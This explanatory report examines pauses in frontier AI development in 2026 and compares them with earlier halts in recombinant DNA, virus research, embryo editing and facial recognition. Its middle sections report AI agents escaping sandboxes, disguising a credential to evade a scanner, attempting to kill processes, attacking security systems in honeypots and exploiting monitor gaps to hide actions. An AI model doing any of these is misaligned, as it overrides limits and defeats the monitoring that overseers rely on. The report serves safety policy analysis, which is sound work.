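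The older pledge was also weak, because a company might have abandoned it once it became expensive. A company that admits this in advance is more honest, but its policy gives the public less to rely on. Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, though it told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incident.

### Pausing together when one model fails

A pause that also bound rivals would remove much of Anthropic's reason for the change. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test, the other developers stop related work. The Future of Life Institute's letter that year requested a moratorium that did not depend on a failed test.

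The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping to design biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, keeps it off the market and does the same with similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from the developer, a public announcement or a shared auditor, and pause work on their own similar models.
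4. The developer isolates the failed model, investigates why it failed and adds safety measures.
5. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to arrange for developers to pause when a model fails a safety test. Developers could act voluntarily, with public pressure as the only sanction. They could sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. They could hire the same auditor and agree to stop whenever any model fails the auditor's tests. Or a government could require the tests and the pauses by law. Each arrangement gives developers less freedom to ignore a failed test than the one before it, but takes more work to establish.

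In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because the scheme is so intrusive, but a threshold that is too high would miss dangerous models. They leave open where to set it.

They also do not define which models count as "similar". Developers could compare architecture, size, training data or compute, and each criterion would produce a different list of models. The comparison would also be difficult in practice. Rivals had never seen the unreleased OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face breach, so they could not have known whether their own models resembled it unless OpenAI had revealed how it was trained. Companies guard that information closely.

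Alaga and Schuett are unsure whether developers should stop related research itself or only stop publishing it. They ask participating companies not to release frontier models with open weights, because such models can't be recalled. Enforcement would depend on goodwill by default, although whistleblower programs or an auditor with the right to inspect documents could help. An agreement between competitors to stop work may also break antitrust law, and they suggest that passing the warnings through a third party could reduce that risk. They still conclude that the scheme is promising.

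### Safety cases before training

If-then rules and coordinated pausing both let work continue until a test reveals danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) instead argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had earlier suggested that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

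A safety case moves the burden of proof, because someone has to show that the run is safe enough before work continues. An if-then rule lets work continue until someone shows that a model is dangerous. The difference matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the refund vendor never thinks to leave a login in its test tickets. The agent passes every test, so the if-then rule has no effect. To write a safety case, the vendor would have to explain why the agent won't use logins it finds, and a reviewer could point out that no test supports the claim.

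Weak evidence is a growing problem because some models can recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI advises developers to track this, since good behavior in a test the model recognizes is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. The first argument gets harder to make as models improve, and the July breach showed how quickly safeguards can fail.

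Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a colleague outside the training team writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the safety case, and the team must answer it. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

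All of these reviewers work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop isn't limited to one level of management. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would prove a sufficiently advanced model safe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior nobody predicted.

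Reviewers might have to stop all frontier training if they demanded the standard of proof expected of a nuclear plant, but requiring safety cases would stop very little if they accepted whatever developers can currently show. Feakins and colleagues call the second outcome "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality for approving a decision already made. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and safety engineers have worried about this problem for years.

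The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or release. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting safety cases by stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. For example, a tendency created in pretraining may become dangerous only once reinforcement learning has made the model persistent. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These reviews partly answer the objection, but pretraining still has no safety case of its own.

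OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman then proposed, in November, extending the principle to the whole industry. Every company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. It wants the first test to be whether people can still monitor what the model does. A numerical limit would avoid the vagueness of "meaningful uplift", but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

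## What happened when AI developers halted their own work?

AI companies say in their safety policies that they would carry out certain halts. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out several in 2026, and their accounts show what stopping work at a frontier company involves. Other organizations also drop AI projects, usually for reasons that safety policies don't mention.

### Why ordinary projects end

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied decisions not to build a proposed AI system and decisions to stop building or using one. They began with a scoping review, a broad survey of writing on a subject. They searched academic databases and the web, screened the first 50 results from each source and kept 48 works. They found 32 more through the citations in those works and another 80 through searches on specific topics. They sorted the reasons for dropping AI projects into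 six categories.

They then looked for real cases in two places. One was the AIAAIC repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. It held 2,109 entries in October 2025, and in 143 of them the organization's response included a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". Chappidi and Singh removed 52 of these because the incident did not involve an AI system or the organization had not really abandoned it, which left 91.

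The other source was a survey of people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. The 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, 23 that seemed justified, and five that went ahead although the respondent thought the organization should have dropped them.

| Category | Typical reasons | Incident cases (of 91) | Abandoned survey projects (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy, misuse | 81 | 3 |
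| Stakeholder feedback | Objections from users, employees or campaigners | 45 or 48 | 6 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data protection law, fear of lawsuits | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Unsuitable data, a model that performs badly | 23 or 26 | 11 |
| Organizational dynamics | Changed priorities, weak support from leaders | 3 or 10 | 8 |
| Resource constraints | Too little money, compute or expertise | 4 | 6 |

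A case can count in several rows. Two numbers appear where the paper's text and summary table differ. The last column counts only the 12 projects that ended, based on the paper's list of individual cases, because the paper's survey totals also include the five that went ahead.

Ethical concerns dominate the 81 incident cases. About half involve discrimination, and about half involve privacy or security. But 77 of the 91 systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them. The database collects controversies, so it usually includes a system only after that system has reached the public and upset someone.

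Inside organizations, projects mostly ended because they weren't working. Of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey, 11 had development problems and only one ended at the deployment stage. One team realized that a colleague's preferred method "was not scientifically rigorous". Another wanted to identify high-risk labor operations but struggled to find confirmed cases to check its model against. The survey is far too small to support percentages, and its respondents were volunteers who preferred to describe projects that had continued. Still, the contrast with the database is plausible, because news outlets rarely cover prototypes that never worked.

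The real reason for halting a project can be hard to identify even in a well-documented case. Critics faulted Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for producing misinformation, but the university's public statement mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh suggest that cost may sometimes persuade an organization when ethical arguments don't. For example, an estimate of the legal bills from a privacy violation gives managers a financial reason to drop a system they arguably should drop anyway.

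Most respondents reported no formal process for deciding whether to build a system. In one of the five projects that went ahead, the respondent had warned about hallucinations (made-up information), but the client wanted an AI product. Many toolkits for responsible AI offer little help with this decision because they assume that the organization has already decided to build.

Organizations also revive systems they have stopped. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but carried on in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance program and, years later, appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh excluded examples like these from their 91 cases, but many survey respondents expected their organizations to return to abandoned projects once they had more time or staff. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organizations write down what would have to change for them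 to revive a project.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The frontier halts of 2026 happened because the models worked well enough to worry the people building them, which is nearly the opposite of what caused the failures in the survey. The table lists the halts that OpenAI and Anthropic described in most detail.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who decided it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
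| OpenAI, long-running model | The model got around limits during internal use | Staff access to the model | Unpublished; over some weeks before July 20 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; until August 28 for the second | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI |
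| Anthropic, next model | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Concern about AI that improves itself | Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones | 14 days per model | Anthropic |

The first halt involved the long-running research model that had escaped its test environment to publish a result on a public website. The model had also disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it was just as persistent when it met a security barrier. Earlier models usually gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one kept looking for a way around. It once disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognize it. Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time, and OpenAI found that a series of steps that each looked acceptable could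 add up to something no one would have approved.

OpenAI's researchers wrote new tests and trained the model to remember instructions that it had been forgetting as long sessions went on. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgment is questionable because one miss was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. A replay is also an imperfect test because the model may behave differently the second time.

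On July 20, OpenAI reported that the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without any serious circumvention of its safeguards. The same day, OpenAI staff linked the Hugging Face breach to the company's own agents. The company had already seen a persistent model try to get around a barrier and had built a monitor in response, but it had focused its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, which did not cover the evaluation that led to the breach.

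### The summer halts

OpenAI's best-known pause consisted of several stops of different lengths. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on July 20 the company shut down the container service it used for training, which ran software in separate packages. It also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. The company restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly. Engineers then reviewed the other workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

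The second reason to stop was that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach, so this pause was based on its capabilities alone.

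OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave no start or end date but later said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while researchers used smaller runs to test the safeguards and look for evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28 and that some small experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

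Much work continued, and OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research". The pause reduced the amount of work and also changed its order, because safety and alignment projects had priority in moving to the more secure environments.

During the halts, engineers worked on the stronger sandboxes and network controls that OpenAI had promised after the breach, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and expanded monitoring of training runs. OpenAI reported that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a figure.

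OpenAI's best evidence of improvement came from a honeypot, a test that leaves a forbidden target within a model's reach. The company gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the breach, and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards. Astra never did, although it still solved some of the tasks.

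The result is encouraging, but it can't show what the pause achieved. It comes from comparing two models, and OpenAI attributes Astra's better behavior to several long-running alignment projects, some in pretraining. Some of that work would presumably have gone ahead without the pause. A model may also behave well in a honeypot only because it recognizes the test.

Astra came out on September 3, two days after OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI at first limited the model's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The company says the summer's work delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders can't tell by how much without the original schedule.

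### The September pause

On September 20, less than four weeks after the large run restarted, another OpenAI model escaped its training environment. The environment should have had no internet connection, but the research model exploited a configuration error and reached an outside company's chatbot, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. OpenAI said it contained the incident, then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

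News reports disagree about the date of the escape. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2, while The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives September 20. OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, supports the later date, since the company resumed work on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began. The earlier date may be a typo for September 20.

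This stop was broader than the two-week pause because it covered evaluation and internal use of frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. OpenAI described only internal work in its statement and gave no indication that customers lost access to models already on the market.

OpenAI spent much of the pause attacking its own defenses. After the Hugging Face breach, it had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for functions such as logging and checking users' identities. It now had teams of AI agents look for ways out. In almost every remaining service, the agents found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. They also found ways to communicate between environments that were supposed to be isolated.

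One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw. The search therefore made other organizations' systems safer too.

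When training resumed, OpenAI kept its frontier models off the live internet altogether. Agents that need to practice browsing now use stored copies of web pages, which makes their training somewhat less realistic. OpenAI calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

OpenAI could have searched for these weaknesses without pausing anything, but the pause meant that no frontier training run had access to them while engineers fixed them. That benefit is limited but real. Such a pause can be short because it needs to last only as long as the repairs.

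It is less clear whether the repairs were good enough. OpenAI reported that its agents found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The word "trivially" means that this finding does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and a more capable model may find one.

These halts also lack a comparison group, and the closest substitute is OpenAI's own history. In early July, OpenAI repaired its systems and restarted its evaluations within days, and agents escaped again almost at once. After the longer summer halts, it described the September escape as the first incident of its kind in about two months. But fewer frontier runs were active for much of that time, so agents had fewer chances to escape. OpenAI was also still discovering past incidents, so the quiet period may partly reflect incidents it had not yet noticed.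 By late October, its review of its agents' activity had led it to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI said the pause had "a real competitive cost", again without giving a figure. It also complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

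OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that September. thezvi gave the reason in the title of his post on the decision, where he called the model "insufficiently aligned". This is perhaps the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished product because of how the model behaved.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, though no accident had prompted the delay. Amodei wrote on November 30 that the company wanted better security and alignment before it began pretraining the model. He considers six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

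A company that stops before anything goes wrong has more choice about when and how to stop. OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, were repairing systems that agents had already broken into.

Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others. It has built highly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show effort, but not how serious the issues were or how many remain. Anthropic itself will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to begin pretraining.

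Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using the time and chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick, because Amodei had made the claim so publicly. A third pointed out that moving researchers away from capability work is a sacrifice in itself. The last reply is the stronger one, but neither settles the question. An outsider would need Anthropic's earlier training schedule and compute records to know what it gave up.

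Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, which had gone public that month. Its shares rose about 10% on the day of the announcement, but many things besides a training delay affect a single day's trading. Any larger cost would come later, from a weaker product.

Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* mentions both decisions without dates or reasons, so these cases add little evidence about how well halts work.

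The 14-day wait has the narrower purpose of slowing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. There is already some reason to worry about this. METR, which Anthropic had accepted as an outside assessor in October, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

The wait may slow Anthropic very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make their work 20% faster, a hypothetical figure, they would lose a little under three days' worth of work by going without it for 14 days. They would lose 12 to 18 days' worth over the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommended. Global News attributes the shorter period to the pressure on labs to satisfy investors as well as safety concerns.

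Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Two weeks could also give testers time to find a dangerous tendency before the model can influence later models. That benefit depends on how much testing Anthropic does in that time and whether a bad result would extend the wait.

### What outside evaluators have found

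Most of the facts about these halts come from the companies themselves. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors given employee-like access inside an AI company, could eventually check such accounts. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tried this arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

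The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, METR also estimated that between 75% and 94% of the relevant activity by agents running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring.

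METR and Redwood published these results on October 22, three weeks after OpenAI had restarted training, but the results do not evaluate the restart. The researchers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The pilot therefore shows that OpenAI's monitoring had serious gaps when the summer halts began, but not how many of them OpenAI fixed during the halts.

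The public also saw only part of the results. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary and let the company remove sensitive information. In some earlier evaluations, they could independently disclose that a company had removed information, but here they couldn't. Both groups expect more openness in future evaluations. There is a reasonable basis for secrecy, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help anyone planning an attack, including a model that reads about them. But it means outsiders have to trust the evaluators as well as the company.

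thezvi welcomed the companies' promise of embedded evaluators but thinks that it has not "entirely survived contact with reality". Labs have intellectual property to protect, he argues, so they are giving evaluators less than the full access of an employee. The companies' worry is that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. That is a real difficulty, but an evaluator who can't see training schedules or compute use can't establish whether a company has really paused.

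thezvi also has a more basic doubt. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would reach that conclusion or why he would then act on it. The halts of 2026 are some evidence that the companies will act, at least for a few weeks and when they expect to continue afterward. Stopping with no prospect of resuming would be a much harder decision, and no frontier company has yet faced it. Amodei doesn't ask the public to rely on his promise alone. In the same essay, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

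## What do earlier halts show, in biology and in facial recognition?

Biologists halted risky work decades before AI developers did, and some of their halts are old enough to judge. Four cases bear on AI. In 1974, geneticists stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. From 2014 to 2017, the US government stopped paying for some research on dangerous viruses. Most of the world has held back from heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. Starting in 2019, American cities and then three large companies restricted police use of facial recognition. The same questions apply to each case: what stopped, who could stop it, how anyone knew whether people complied, what ended the halt, how people used the time, and whether the work moved elsewhere.

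### Recombinant DNA

By 1974, biologists could join a piece of foreign DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and grow the result in *E. coli*. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread. In July, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution in work with other animal DNA.

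The eleven signatories could not order anyone to stop, but several of them had developed the methods and were using them, so some of the people best placed to do the experiments had committed themselves to stopping. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that waiting might mean giving up worthwhile research. The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

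*Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a history by the US National Library of Medicine, describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this judgment depends on what people in a small field knew about each other's work, and it can't cover secret work. At about this time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden weapons program that later applied genetic engineering to pathogens.

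The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. Time's *Doomsday* counts 134 scientists there, and the National Library of Medicine counts 150. The scientists replaced the seven-month-old moratorium, which *Doomsday* calls a stopgap, with containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. Those experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. NIH turned the recommendations into binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years as the feared harms failed to appear.

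The moratorium gave biologists time to agree on engineering controls, much as OpenAI used its September pause to close routes to the internet. It also came before there was much money in the field. Herbert Boyer, one of the signatories, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified.

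### Research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Some of it makes viruses more contagious to study how that might happen in nature. After two groups made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, flu researchers stopped such work for about a year, as Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories revived the debate over this research. That October, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or more transmissible between them through the air.

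The U.S. government used its power as a funder to impose this halt, but did not use all of it. Work under contract had to stop, while scientists with existing grants were only asked to pause voluntarily, according to the government's FAQ. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. By the end, it had paused 21 and then funded 10 of them through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The pause also affected some American-funded research abroad, holding up proposals by Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands. It did not cover privately funded research, which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch wanted to include.

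Funders relied largely on scientists to assess their own experiments, and it was hard to tell which experiments the pause covered. In 2016, NIH staff warned EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that passed grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that its work with hybrid bat coronaviruses might fall under the pause. EcoHealth disagreed, and NIH let the work continue on condition that the scientists stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Federal auditors found in 2023 that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively and that EcoHealth had filed a progress report almost two years late. NIH says the viruses in those experiments could not have become the one that causes COVID-19 because they were too different from it.

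Officials had planned to lift the pause in less than a year, once the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research, but it lasted three years and two months. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that the pause produced a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, a paper on ethics, two symposia, and a six-page framework with eight criteria for funding decisions. The government's advisers had finished by June 2016, and officials spent nearly half of the pause turning their advice into policy.

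Francis Collins, then head of NIH, did not consider the new policy a particularly significant change. Reviews under the policy could stop experiments, but very few experiments were reviewed. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, lists only four projects. Reviewers approved two that the pause had affected, with changes meant to lower the risk, and NIH released their funding in 2019. They rejected the parts of the other two that would have made pathogens more dangerous.

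The US government again suspended funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in 2025, on President Trump's order. In July 2026, officials issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment on any biological agent if the results could seriously harm society. Each year, an independent body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declare harmless, a check that the 2014 pause lacked. Scientists who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But according to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law.

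The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new reviews. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects are suspended, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics in the article point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording could be too loose or too strict. An exact list of three viruses had left out other dangerous pathogens, and the broader rule now covers research that few people feared.

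### Heritable genome editing

The organizers of an international summit in Washington declared in December 2015 that it would be "irresponsible" to use heritable gene editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, so the restraint applied only to starting a pregnancy. Some governments backed it with law. Since 2015, for example, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials.

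In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited the work, but no regulator caught him. The news broke when a journalist found his trial in a public registry, shortly before he planned to announce it himself. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none stopped him. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

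In response to the breach, China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019), Lander, Baylis, Zhang and colleagues proposed a fixed period, perhaps five years, in which no country would allow heritable editing. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and found broad support at home. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 letter, also signed the proposal. Baylis, Darnovsky, Hasson and colleagues surveyed national rules in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020). Of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited the practice, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

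Only He Jiankui's group is publicly known to have broken the restraint on starting pregnancies with edited embryos, although the tools are cheap and fertility clinics are common. One reason is probably low demand, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. Other groups may also have done so secretly. He Jiankui publicized his work because he wanted scientific fame, whereas a clinic serving private clients would have good reason to stay quiet. Commercial interest is growing. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a startup whose backers include Sam Altman, had been looking for countries that would allow embryo editing. The company says it is still doing early research.

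### Facial recognition

San Francisco banned its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition in May 2019, and about twenty other American cities and counties adopted similar rules. A city council controls only its own departments, however, and in 2024 The Washington Post found that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's five requests produced no matches, but Austin's officers received the results of at least 13 searches.

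Some bans on police use of facial recognition were short-lived. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, which the legislature gave the next year. New Orleans adopted a ban in December 2020, then allowed searches in violent crime cases from 2022. The Washington Post later reported that the city's police had also been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network, outside the revised rules.

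IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their facial recognition software in June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling "general purpose" facial recognition. Amazon announced in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it would halt police use of its software for a year, which it hoped would give Congress time to pass rules. Reuters' *Microsoft bans face-recognition sales to police as Big Tech take a stand* (2020) reported that Microsoft would not sell the technology to police until there was federal regulation. According to Reason's *Microsoft and Amazon Adopt Temporary Bans on Police Use*, Microsoft's condition was a national law "grounded in human rights".

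Congress never passed a law on facial recognition, and two of the halts have lasted longer than planned. Amazon extended its moratorium on police use indefinitely in 2021, and the AWS service terms still included it in May 2026. Microsoft's product terms still barred US police departments from using its facial recognition services in September 2026.

Amazon's halt is narrower than it first sounded. The terms cover only face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that the original announcement did not mention criminal investigations. The limit appears in archived copies of the terms from June 26, 2020, about two weeks later. The FBI has since used Amazon's software to search images and video for items such as weapons. Amazon says this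 doesn't break the moratorium because the software has many functions besides matching faces. The FBI declined to say which functions it can use. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that Amazon denies a former employee's allegation, made in a British lawsuit, that it sold the service to UK police.

IBM's promise was also open to interpretation. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government to build a system offering facial recognition to immigration and police officials, according to Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. IBM told reporters that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment, as quoted in WRAL TechWire's *Amnesty International exec questions IBM's $70M facial recognition deal with UK* (2023). Whether it was depends on what counts as "general purpose", a term IBM had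 chosen.

Police in most places could still buy the technology. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* noted at the time that other vendors kept serving them. The three companies affected who sold facial recognition to police more than how much police used it.

### Why some halts held better

| | Recombinant DNA | Virus research, 2014–2017 | Heritable editing | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
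| What stopped | Two kinds of experiment | New federal money for some work on three types of virus | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Use by some cities; some sales to police |
| Who could stop it | The scientists | Funding agencies | National governments | City councils; the companies |
| How anyone knew | Colleagues | Scientists' reports to funders | Publicity and journalists | Contracts, public records, journalists |
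| What ended it | Containment rules, after 7 months | A review policy, after 38 months | Still in force | Some bans loosened; Amazon's and Microsoft's halts continue |
| Use of the time | Designing containment | Assessing risks, writing criteria | Research, debate, new laws | Waiting for Congress |
| Where work moved | A secret Soviet program lay outside it | Private money remained available | One known breach, in China | Neighboring forces and other vendors |

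The recombinant DNA moratorium, which was narrow and involved few people, held best. A geneticist who gave up two kinds of experiment still had plenty of other work. Researchers on the two virus projects that later won approval kept their grants during the pause and spent the money on other research. Facial recognition involved many sellers and thousands of police forces, so a force that lost one supplier could use another. A narrow halt is easier to agree to, but people then argue about what it covers, as EcoHealth and Amazon did.

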